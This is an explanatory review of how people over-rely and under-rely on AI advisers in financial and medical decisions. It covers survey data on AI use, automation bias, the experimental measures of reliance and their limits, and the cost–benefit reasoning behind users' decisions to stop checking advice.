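# Over-reliance on AI advisers in financial and medical decisions, and interfaces that keep users checking

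## AI advisers in finance and medicine, and what over-reliance on them means

An AI adviser is an automated system that recommends a decision, which a person may accept, change or reject. In finance, the recommendation may be a portfolio, or a choice between paying off debt and saving. In medicine, it may be a diagnosis, a warning about a patient's condition, or advice on whether to see a doctor about a symptom. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation when the user could have detected the error or done better without the advice. Under-reliance means rejecting a recommendation that is right and better than the user's own judgement. Researchers first studied these errors among pilots and plant operators. Automated advice has since spread to hospitals and brokerage accounts, and is now available to anyone with a phone.

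### Three kinds of adviser

A robo-adviser is an online service that uses a questionnaire to choose an investment portfolio and usually manages it automatically. Customers enter their age, income and savings, when they expect to spend the money, and how they would react if their investments lost, say, a fifth of their value. Software converts the answers into a risk score and uses it to select one of a small number of ready-made portfolios, typically funds of shares and bonds, with more shares at higher scores. The service then rebalances the portfolio to keep it at the target mix. Suppose the target is 60% shares and 40% bonds, and the customer deposits $10,000. If the shares gain 25% while the bonds stay flat, the account holds $7,500 in shares and $4,000 in bonds, so shares now make up about 65%. The software sells $600 of shares and buys bonds with the proceeds, which restores the target.

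The customer therefore makes several decisions on the first day (how to answer the questionnaire, whether to accept the proposed portfolio, and how much to invest) and almost none afterwards. A careless answer can affect the account for years, and so can a relevant fact that the questionnaire did not ask about.

A diagnostic tool analyzes an image or a patient's record. For a mammogram or a photograph of a mole, it may return a category or outline a suspicious region. For a record, it combines blood results, pulse, temperature and other measurements into a risk score, which estimates the chance that the patient has, or will soon develop, a condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital usually sets a threshold above which the score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also produces more false alarms. For each patient, the clinician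 must decide whether to accept the result, reject it, or order another test.

A chat assistant is a general-purpose language model, such as ChatGPT, that answers questions in conversation. Users write their questions in their own words, so they also decide what information the assistant receives. In WXXI News' *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, an NPR story from 2026, the financial planner Danielle Harrison describes testing an AI model by telling it that her husband was joining her firm and asking how they should structure the business. The model first recommended an S corporation, a type of company with some tax advantages, without expressing any doubt. As Harrison added facts, the recommendation changed to an LLC, another type of company. She kept pressing because she knew the subject, and someone who didn't would have had little reason to continue after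 the first answer.

The user of a chat assistant makes every decision, including less obvious ones, such as when to stop asking questions. Most people seem to want to keep the final decision. In PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Money Prompt*, 16% of respondents in July to September 2026 were interested in letting AI manage their money directly, down from 20% in the autumn of 2025. But four in ten of the consumers who used generative AI for money management said that it had fully or mostly replaced their previous approach. Users may therefore keep the final decision but no longer do the work that used to come before it.

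### How many people use them

Surveys by the data analytics company JD Power put the share of people who use AI for help with their finances at between 40% and 53%. In a 2026 survey of 4,000 people, 40% said they had done so in the previous three months, WXXI News reports. More than a third of those users said the advice had helped them make smarter financial decisions. JD Power's *Retail Banks Expand Financial Advice but Struggle to Drive Sustained Customer Engagement* (2026), a study of bank customers, gives 53% for the same length of time. In a July 2025 survey, 51% of consumers said they had used an AI tool for "financial advice or information" in the past three months.

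Gallup's number is much lower. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp, 2026), a study Gallup ran with the financial services firm Edward Jones, found that 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools for it. Three-quarters of US adults had sought guidance, so about 14% of all US adults had used AI tools this way.

The three JD Power figures come from different groups of people and differently worded questions, so the fall from 51% to 40% may not be a real decline. The gap between JD Power and Gallup probably has more to do with what respondents count as guidance. Gallup offered a list of sources, and 73% of guidance-seekers picked their own internet research. Someone who read an AI summary at the top of a search page could easily have chosen only that answer. These surveys can place the share of American adults who use AI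 for financial guidance only between about a seventh and a half.

*Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026), an Associated Press report on the same Gallup poll, lists robo-advisers among the sources that fewer than about two in ten guidance-seekers had used. In Ireland, 21% of respondents to the Department of Finance's 2026 banking survey had used AI for information or advice on financial products, according to The Journal's *Would you trust AI to give you financial advice?* In Canada, JD Power (2026) found that 41% of people who used AI tools had consulted them about personal finances, and that 73% of those who took financial advice from AI acted on it.

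The health figures agree more closely. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, reports in *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) that 32% of 1,343 US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. This is the nearest counterpart to JD Power's 40%, which covers three months. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam surveyed 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and a quarter of all adults used them to diagnose symptoms. In May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults consulted AI tools about health at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. However, YouGov found that only 8% of Americans turn to AI first for health information, compared with 24% who turn to a search engine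 and 22% who turn to a professional.

Of users who had asked a chatbot about their physical health, 42% told KFF that they did not follow up with a doctor or other professional. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a survey that Gallup and West Health ran in late 2025, in which 14% of recent users said that AI information or advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. The surveys recorded that people accepted advice but not whether it was correct, so these figures are not rates of over-reliance. Someone who stays at home with a cold on a chatbot's advice, for example, has probably done the right thing. The surveys also leave out diagnostic tools, whose users are clinicians.

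### Errors, and trust that is not an error

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the available information allows. One common reason users fail to do this is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence. Over-reliance is a user's behaviour in a particular case rather than this general tendency, and it can have other causes, such as a doctor's lack of time when there are forty patients to see.

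Over-reliance takes two forms. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alarm. This counts as over-reliance because the user treats the lack of an alarm as advice to do nothing. The examples below are invented, except for the S corporation example, which is adapted from Harrison's test.

| Error | In medicine | In finance |
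|---|---|---|
| Commission | A sepsis alert appears for a patient whose record already explains the abnormal readings, and the doctor starts treatment without opening the record. | A business owner registers an S corporation on a chat assistant's first answer, although facts she could have supplied favour an LLC. |
| Omission | Software marks nothing on a chest X-ray, and the radiologist passes over a visible nodule. | A robo-adviser's customer decides to buy a house next year. No warning arrives, and the deposit stays mostly in shares. |
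| Under-reliance | A doctor dismisses a correct warning about two drugs because the previous five warnings were false. | An investor swaps a suitable, diversified portfolio for three companies he knows by name. |

It is reasonable to follow an adviser that is usually better than oneself, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a doctor and a tool each sort the same 100 scans into "disease" and "no disease". The doctor alone gets 80 right and the tool gets 90. They disagree on 20 scans, of which the tool is right on 15 and the doctor on 5. If nothing distinguishes those 5 scans from the other 15, the doctor does best to accept the tool's answer on all 20, which gives 90 correct answers instead of 80. A researcher who knew the correct answers could count the five cases in which the doctor would have done better alone as over-reliance. But the doctor's trust was justified, because the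 doctor had no way to identify those cases at the time.

If something does distinguish the five, such as blurred scans or earlier surgery that the tool's inputs leave out, a doctor who looks can recover some or all of them and finish with as many as 95. Checking helps only to the extent that it separates the tool's errors from the doctor's own, so advice to check more is of little use unless it explains what to look for. Accepting the same mistake can therefore be over-reliance in one person and not in another. Harrison could have caught the wrong company type, but many of her clients could not have. If they can fairly be criticized at all, it is for not asking somebody who could.

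A good overall record can also hide situations in which an adviser shouldn't be trusted. Taha Choukhmane of the MIT Sloan School of Management and his co-authors had 1,000 adults write prompts asking an AI model for financial advice, then simulated the lifetime effects of following the answers. The work was still unpublished when WXXI News described it. People who followed the advice would have ended up with more savings overall, but after a job loss the model recommended spending cuts that the researchers considered too harsh, and it did not suggest drawing on savings meant for such moments. On this evidence, a saver could reasonably follow the model's general advice to save more and invest, but should check its advice about a job loss much more carefully.

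Trust in this sense also differs from the trust people report in polls. Only 3% of US adults have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise, according to Kemp, and only 4% of recent users strongly trust the accuracy of AI health information, according to Raynes and Maese. Some of these users skipped seeing a doctor anyway, so low stated trust evidently does little to prevent over-reliance. People may be counting on their ability to spot a bad answer. KFF found that 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell whether its information was true or false, compared with 51% of everyone else. Experiments are needed to test whether they can.

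### From the cockpit to the clinic

Much of the early evidence on over-reliance comes from aviation. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. When the autopilot was off, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell steeply. In later simulator work by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, though the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would not. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called the two opposite failures misuse and disuse, which correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance.

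The argument that still shapes the field dates from 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied the operators of industrial processes, published *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge observed that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails. Watching is tiring, and people do it badly when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skill that the operator no longer practises, and more of it than before, because conditions are abnormal. Operators of automated plants therefore need more training than their predecessors did, although managers had expected them to need less. Bainbridge also pointed out that if engineers install a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, it is unclear by what standard the person should approve its decisions.

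Medicine met the same problem with clinical decision support, the software that checks prescriptions, flags abnormal results and suggests diagnoses. These systems can improve clinicians' decisions overall, but their wrong advice can also lead a clinician to abandon a correct judgement. The parallel with flying is weaker for retail investors. A pilot who doubts an alert can look at another gauge, and a radiologist can look at the scan again, but a retail investor has no comparable check, because a portfolio that is too risky for its owner looks fine, even excellent, until the market falls.

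### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use an algorithm that outperforms the alternative. It leads to under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with money depending on accuracy. Participants who had watched the model perform, and therefore seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

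Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite pattern in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Participants made a numerical estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. They moved further towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told the same advice came from people. Experienced forecasters, however, discounted the algorithm's advice, which made their estimates less accurate.

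The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies turned against a model after seeing it err, whereas those in Logg and colleagues' studies got no feedback on how well the algorithm had done. Most people who ask a chat assistant about a rash or a pension are closer to Logg's participants, since they seldom learn whether the last answer was right.

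## How reliance on advice is measured

Researchers measure reliance by recording, for each case, whether the advice was right and whether the user accepted it. The table below sorts 1,000 invented cases in this way. The adviser is right in 900 of them. The user rejects 40% of its wrong answers but also 5% of its correct ones.

| | Advice right (900 cases) | Advice wrong (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
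| User accepts | 855 (final answer right) | 60 (final answer wrong) |
| User rejects | 45 (final answer wrong) | 40 (final answer right) |

Suppose a user receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and rejects 45 of the right ones and accepts 60 of the wrong ones. In many papers, the over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that users accept, which here is 60%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject, here 5%. The user accepts 915 recommendations in all, an acceptance rate of 91.5%, and ends with 895 right answers, an accuracy of 89.5%.

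*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Thirteen reported over-reliance as a separate measure, and only eight reported under-reliance. When an experiment measures only over-reliance, researchers can't tell whether a warning improved users' judgement or made them reject more advice, good and bad alike.

### When checking helps

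Someone who accepted every recommendation in the table would get 900 cases right, five more than the user who checks, because that user corrects 40 errors but makes 45 new ones.

Suppose the adviser's accuracy falls to 60%, perhaps because its cases no longer resemble those it was built on, while the user's habits stay the same. The user keeps 570 of the 600 correct answers and catches 160 of the 400 errors, ending with 730 right answers. Accepting all the advice would have given 600.

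The general condition is short. Let p be the adviser's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the user corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the user wrongly overrides. Accuracy with checking is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c, and accuracy without it is p. Checking therefore raises accuracy when (1 − p)c is greater than pf, or

c / f > p / (1 − p).

The user's ratio of c to f is 40 to 5, or 8. An adviser with 90% accuracy requires a ratio above 9, and one with 60% accuracy requires only 1.5. This user breaks even when the adviser is right about 89% of the time. Put another way, more than half of the user's overrides must be right. In the table, 40 of 85 are. (If a case has more than two possible answers, an error counts as corrected only when the user's replacement is right.)

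A user who can't tell good advice from bad rejects both at the same rate, so c equals f, and checking lowers accuracy whenever the adviser is right more than half the time. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who accepts 70% of the recommendations from an adviser that is 70% accurate, but can't tell which are right. The user's expected accuracy is 58%.

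The condition counts all errors as equally bad and ignores the time that checking takes. If the 40 errors the user catches are missed cancers and the 45 wrong overrides lead to unnecessary scans, most hospitals would want this user to keep checking. Checking does more good than harm if catching an error matters more than 1.125 times (45/40) as much as avoiding a wrong override.

### Why the user's own answer matters

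Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance only if the user could have avoided the mistake, and the two-by-two table can't show whether they could. If two dermatologists accept a tool's wrong classification of a melanoma as harmless, the table counts them in the same cell, even if one would have made the same mistake without the tool and the other abandoned a correct diagnosis because of it.

In most experiments, participants therefore answer first, then see the advice, then give a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this design to older research on human advice, in which a "judge" gets advice from an "advisor" and makes the decision. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used two or more steps. Here are the 1,000 cases again, with invented first answers added.

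| User's first answer | Advice | Cases | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | Keeps the answer in all 720 |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | Switches in 135, keeps the wrong answer in 45 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | Keeps the right answer in 40, switches in 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | Keeps the wrong answer in all 50 |

The user accepts 60 wrong recommendations, but only 10 of them replace a right answer. In the other 50 cases, the user had already made the same mistake.

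Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) based two rates on this distinction in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switches to the right answer, out of those where the user starts out wrong and the advice is right. Here it is 135 of 180, or 75%. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the user keeps the right answer, out of those where the user starts out right and the advice is wrong. Here it is 40 of 50, or 80%. A perfect user would score 100% on both. The rates leave out every case in which the user's first answer matches the advice, because nobody can observe which one the user is relying on. They therefore miss cases in which wrong advice confirms a user's mistake and may stop the user from taking a second look.

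Schemmer and colleagues measured both rates in 199 people who each classified 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, first alone and then with the verdict of an AI model. For half of the participants, the screen also highlighted the words that had influenced the model. Without highlighting, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. This means that when participants disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer about 30% of the time when it was right and about 28% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore seem to have mostly kept their own answers whether or not the advice was right, although the researchers took the 72% as a sign that participants could recognize wrong advice. With highlighting, the switching rates were about 39% and 31%, so participants were slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, but the rise in relative AI reliance was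 only just statistically significant.

Asking participants for an answer before they see the advice also changes what researchers are measuring. People may cling to an answer once they have given it, and many real tools show their recommendation together with the case. For both reasons, Schoeffer and colleagues chose to analyse the setup in which the case and the advice appear together. Experimenters can avoid asking for a first answer by randomly assigning some participants to work without advice. Those participants' results show how well people do unaided on average, but not what a particular user would have answered in a particular case.

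### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, a user can accept part of the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose an investor plans to hold 80% of her savings in shares. A robo-adviser recommends 50%, and she settles on 65%. Her weight of advice is (65 − 80) / (50 − 80) = 0.5, so she moved halfway to the recommendation. Ignoring the advice would give 0 and adopting it would give 1. A result above 1 would mean she went past the recommendation, and a negative result would mean she moved away from it.

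The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because the gap is zero, and small gaps produce erratic values. If the investor had started at 52%, changing her estimate by two points would move her score from 0 to 1. Averages can also mislead, because a group in which half the people ignore the advice and half adopt it fully has the same average as one in which everyone moves halfway.

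The weight of advice measures how far someone moves towards the advice, regardless of whether the advice is good. If the investor won't need the money for 30 years but entered three on the questionnaire, the recommendation of 50% is based on a mistake, and moving halfway towards it is partly over-reliance. If she does need the money in three years, even 65% is probably too much, and she has moved too little. Judging her final choice requires a standard for the right portfolio, which is harder to agree on than whether a review is fake.

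### How well the user could have done

The meaning of a rate of 75% or 80% depends on how much the user could have achieved. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares real users with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the user's first answer and the advice, and makes the best possible choice between the two answers.

The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the adviser. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the same calculation under the name "switch fraction". For example, if the user and the adviser disagree in 230 cases and the user switches to the adviser's answer in 145, the reliance level is 63%.

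The framework then needs two reference scores. The baseline is the higher of the scores from always following the adviser and always keeping one's own first answer. The user alone gets 770 cases right and the adviser 900, so the baseline is 900. The benchmark is the score of the ideal decision-maker. If the case files contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is 950, because both answers are wrong in the other 50 cases. Combining the user's and adviser's answers can therefore add at most 50 correct decisions to the baseline. If the files contained nothing that distinguished the adviser's errors from its correct answers, the benchmark would fall to 900.

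The ideal decision-maker follows the adviser in 180 of the 230 disagreements, or 78%. The user follows it in only 63%, and so under-relies on it, even though the over-reliance rate from the two-by-two table is 60%. Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published work. People do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little, but under the conventional analysis their error is accepting its mistakes.

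To separate the causes, the framework compares the user with an ideal decision-maker who has the same reliance level. With only 145 switches, the ideal decision-maker would use them all to follow right advice and finish with 915 right answers. The drop from 950 to 915 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the adviser too rarely or too often. The drop from 915 to the user's actual 895 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the adviser in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the possible gain of 50, which gives 0.7 and 0.4. The two ratios add up to more than 1 because the user does worse than the baseline.

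The two losses call for different remedies. Telling people how accurate the adviser is may correct how often they follow it, but it won't help much if they already follow it about as often as they should and do so in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues found this second problem when they re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants answered questions from the US law school admission test with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did accept more advice than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of their loss, most of which came from choosing the wrong recommendations to accept.

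In Lai and Tan's separate experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would barely have beaten it, so no interface could have produced a large gain over the AI alone. The re-analyses estimate the best possible score from each experiment's own data, which tends to overstate it, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

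### What people and AI achieve together

The invented user does much better with the adviser than without it, but slightly worse than the adviser does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found this pattern on average across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and drew 370 comparisons from them. To combine different kinds of score, it used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores and corrects for small samples.

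People working with AI performed better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever performed better alone, people or AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This shortfall was 0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks such as writing or making images, combining people and AI showed a gain of 0.19, but the evidence was too weak to rule out no effect.

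The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better alone. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. One set of experiments, which used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks, may explain why. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. To beat this AI in either task, people needed a ratio of c to f above 2.7, and only those looking at birds reached it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which is plausible, but their analysis didn't test it.

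The average shortfall may not be a fixed fact about people. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Most of the studies never told participants whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI failed. Combined human–AI results were somewhat better in the studies that did tell them, though the evidence is tentative.

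Newer AI systems have not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new since the earlier analysis. People working with AI beat people working alone by 0.53. They fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35, or by 0.20 after the researchers removed outlying experiments. However, only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The direction of the result, which matches that of the conventional analysis, deserves more confidence than its size.

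Neither analysis measures over-reliance. A human-AI combination can underperform because people accept bad advice, reject good advice, or both. The experiments also vary so much that their averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital or brokerage.

### Limits of acceptance rates, trust ratings and simulated errors

An acceptance rate is a very poor measure of decision quality. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, a user accepts 7 of 10 recommendations from an adviser that is right in 7. All ten decisions are correct if the user accepts exactly the right recommendations, but only four are if the three rejections all fall on good advice. Accuracy is also ambiguous when researchers don't report which advice users accepted. If users start at 50% accuracy with this adviser, one interface could raise that to 60% by making them accept far less advice, all of it correct. Another could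 reach 60% by making them accept 90% of the advice and reject only correct advice. Users of the second interface would be highly vulnerable if the adviser got worse.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that explanations affected the acceptance of right and wrong advice differently, so the gain is not evidence that participants got better at telling right advice from wrong.

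Trust ratings are a weak guide to behaviour in experiments as well as in polls. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on the AI tended to follow it more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even if ratings predicted behaviour perfectly, they would show only how much advice people accepted, not whether it was right.

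Many experiments also make the adviser wrong far more often than a real product would be. Schemmer and colleagues used a model with 86% accuracy but selected the test reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong. This is a sensible way to collect enough errors from 16 reviews per person, but it makes checking look more valuable than it would be in practice. With an adviser that is right half the time, the user from the 1,000-case example would score 67.5%, which is 17.5 points higher than if they accepted all the advice. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, the same user would score half a point lower than if they accepted all of it.

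The rate at which users catch errors in the laboratory may not hold elsewhere either. Someone who sees one error a month may have less reason to stay alert than someone who sees an error in every second case. About a third of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI, and 20 of the 22 tested lay people or online crowd workers. Errors scripted by a researcher may be easier or harder to spot than those of a real model, and a crowd worker's catch rate on hotel reviews is weak evidence about a radiologist's on chest X-rays.

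## Why users stop checking and how their own skill can fade

People who accept advice without checking it often have a sensible reason. Checks take time, and most of them find nothing. A check is worth making when

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose a saver asks a chat assistant whether to move her pension, and following a wrong answer would cost her $5,000. She would catch 40% of wrong answers by reading the pension's rules for an hour. That check is worth $20 (0.01 × 0.4 × $5,000) if the assistant is wrong in 1% of such cases, and $200 if it is wrong in 10%. If she values an hour at $30, she would reasonably skip the check at the 1% error rate and make it at the 10% rate.

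The formula does not account for checks that lead people to reject good advice. If an hour with the rules also made her reject one in 200 right answers, and each such mistake cost $5,000, she would lose an average of about $25 per check. With an assistant that is wrong 1% of the time, she would then do better not to check, even if her time were worth nothing.

### How a run of good advice ends the checking

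The saver doesn't know the error rate, so she has to estimate it from experience. Suppose she starts by thinking the assistant is equally likely to be good (wrong 1% of the time) or poor (wrong 10% of the time). She then expects it to be wrong 5.5% of the time, which makes a check worth $110. Later she learns that 30 answers in a row were right. A good assistant would get 30 in a row right 74% of the time and a poor one only 4%, so she can be about 95% sure that hers is good. A check is now worth slightly less than $30, so she stops checking.

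This reasoning is sound if she knows that the 30 answers were right. But her checks miss 60% of errors, so 30 checks that find nothing are much weaker evidence than 30 confirmed answers. If she has no other evidence, she should make 77 checks before she stops. Someone who assumes an answer is right because they found no error in it will stop checking far too early.

When she stops checking, she also loses the information she would need to decide when to start again. If the pension rules change and the assistant is now wrong 10% of the time, she saves $30 but forgoes $200 each time she skips a check, and she has no way of noticing. An occasional check is therefore worth more than the formula implies, because it also updates her estimate of the error rate.

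In experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) found that people accepted an adviser's errors that they could easily have seen. Participants looked at pictures of tissue samples, each with 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had an invented disease. For half of the participants, more dark cells than light meant disease, and for the other half it was the reverse. A simulated AI labelled each sample positive or negative. It was right on 50 of 60 samples and wrong on all ten that had 40% of one colour and 60% of the other. None of those ten appeared among the first ten samples, so participants had time to get used to good advice.

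In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the AI's labels misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten problem samples, compared with 0.69 for those who worked alone. In the second, with 199 online volunteers, those who used the AI made more errors on the last five problem samples than on the first five. Growing trust would explain the increase, although Vicente and Matute note that fatigue could have contributed.

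Limited evidence suggests the same carry-over among clinicians. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants who placed more trust in one recommendation tended to place more in the next, though the study can't show that the first caused the second. They rejected half of the wrong recommendations and about one in six of the right ones. Even if they had made the correct decision every time they rejected a wrong recommendation, they would have been more accurate than if they had always followed the AI only if it was right less than 75% of the time.

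### Wording, time and shared responsibility

A user who could tell doubtful answers from safe ones would check only the doubtful ones. Suppose 5 of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong, and it expresses doubt in 20 answers, including 4 of the wrong ones. With the saver's figures, a check is worth $400 on each of those 20 answers and $25 on each of the other 80. If all 100 answers sound equally sure, a check is worth $100 on any of them, and the saver can't tell which to check first.

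Chat assistants can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, as Harrison found when she asked about company types. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations from language models also made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, the advice was a single word on a bright orange or blue label. The researchers suspect the labels drew attention away from the samples, which took more effort to read, but they did not try a plainer label or one that expressed doubt.

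Time pressure makes checking harder to justify. Suppose a doctor sees 40 patients a day and needs three minutes to check a tool's result for each, or two hours in total. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time and the doctor catches 40% of its errors, two hours of checking a day will catch about one error every six working days. Most doctors with a full waiting room would use that time for something else. Hurry probably makes the remaining checks worse as well. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists heavy caseloads and interruptions among the factors that reduce vigilance.

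Less human checking does not always lead to worse decisions. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their screening mammograms read with AI support or by the usual two radiologists. AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with it, compared with 5.0 without it. A hospital with a tool this good would waste a lot of expert time if it kept the old amount of reading for every scan.

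Responsibility affects whether users check, because the person who does the checking may not be the one who benefits. A doctor spends three minutes on a check that could protect the patient from the tool's mistake. Doctors may also expect less blame for a mistake made by following the hospital's system than for one made by overruling it. Sánchez notes that an AI's developers, the hospital that installs it and the clinicians who use it share accountability for its advice, whereas one identifiable clinician is accountable for an unaided decision.

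Two people who share the work of checking can miss more errors than one person working alone. If each independently catches 40% of errors, together they catch 64%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and their rates fall to 20%, together they catch 36%, less than the 40% one careful person would catch alone. The same thing can happen when a doctor thinks of the software as a second checker. Holding people accountable seems to help. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants who expected to account for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer automation errors.

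### Advice whose quality the user may never learn

All of this assumes that users have some idea how often the adviser is wrong. They often don't with financial and medical advice, because both are credence goods, a term the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. A buyer can judge a chair before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it, but may never find out how good a credence good was. A driver whose mechanic replaces the brake discs knows the car stops, but not whether the old discs would have lasted another two years.

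Most customers can't tell from their returns whether their adviser chose good investments, because returns vary too much from year to year. Suppose a robo-adviser puts a customer in a portfolio that earns one percentage point a year less, on average, than an equally risky alternative. If the gap between the two returns typically varies by five points from year to year, the average gap after n years is uncertain by about 5/√n points. To distinguish a one-point gap clearly from luck, she would need that uncertainty to shrink to about half a point, which takes 100 years. She can still read the fees off her statement.

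Bad medical advice can also go unnoticed because many patients get better whatever they do. Someone who stays at home with a rash on a chatbot's advice and recovers learns almost nothing about whether the advice was good. Mistakes that quickly cause serious harm, such as a burst appendix, do come to light, but when the harm develops slowly, the person who made the mistake may never hear of it. A doctor who misses a growth in the bowel usually finds out only if a cancer appears years later, and perhaps not even then if the patient has moved to another hospital.

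Missing feedback is only part of the problem. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether prompt feedback would prevent over-reliance, using two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless because both groups responded to the drug in the same way.

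In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" but only 56% of those labelled "lowly sensitive", so many patients who needed the drug didn't get it. The physicians then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. The average rating was 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the lowly sensitive ones.

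The second experiment gave 118 physicians a drug that had no effect. 70% of their patients recovered whether or not they received it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians gave the drug to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively.

*When Success Is Not Enough* explains that judging a treatment requires subtracting the recovery rate without it from the recovery rate with it. The physicians' own choices made this hard. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated, too few to show what would have happened without the drug. Counting the patients who took the drug and got better is easier. In the second experiment, the physicians followed the labels and treated twice as many highly sensitive patients as others, so this count would have come to about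 16 highly sensitive patients and 8 others, which looked like evidence for the labels.

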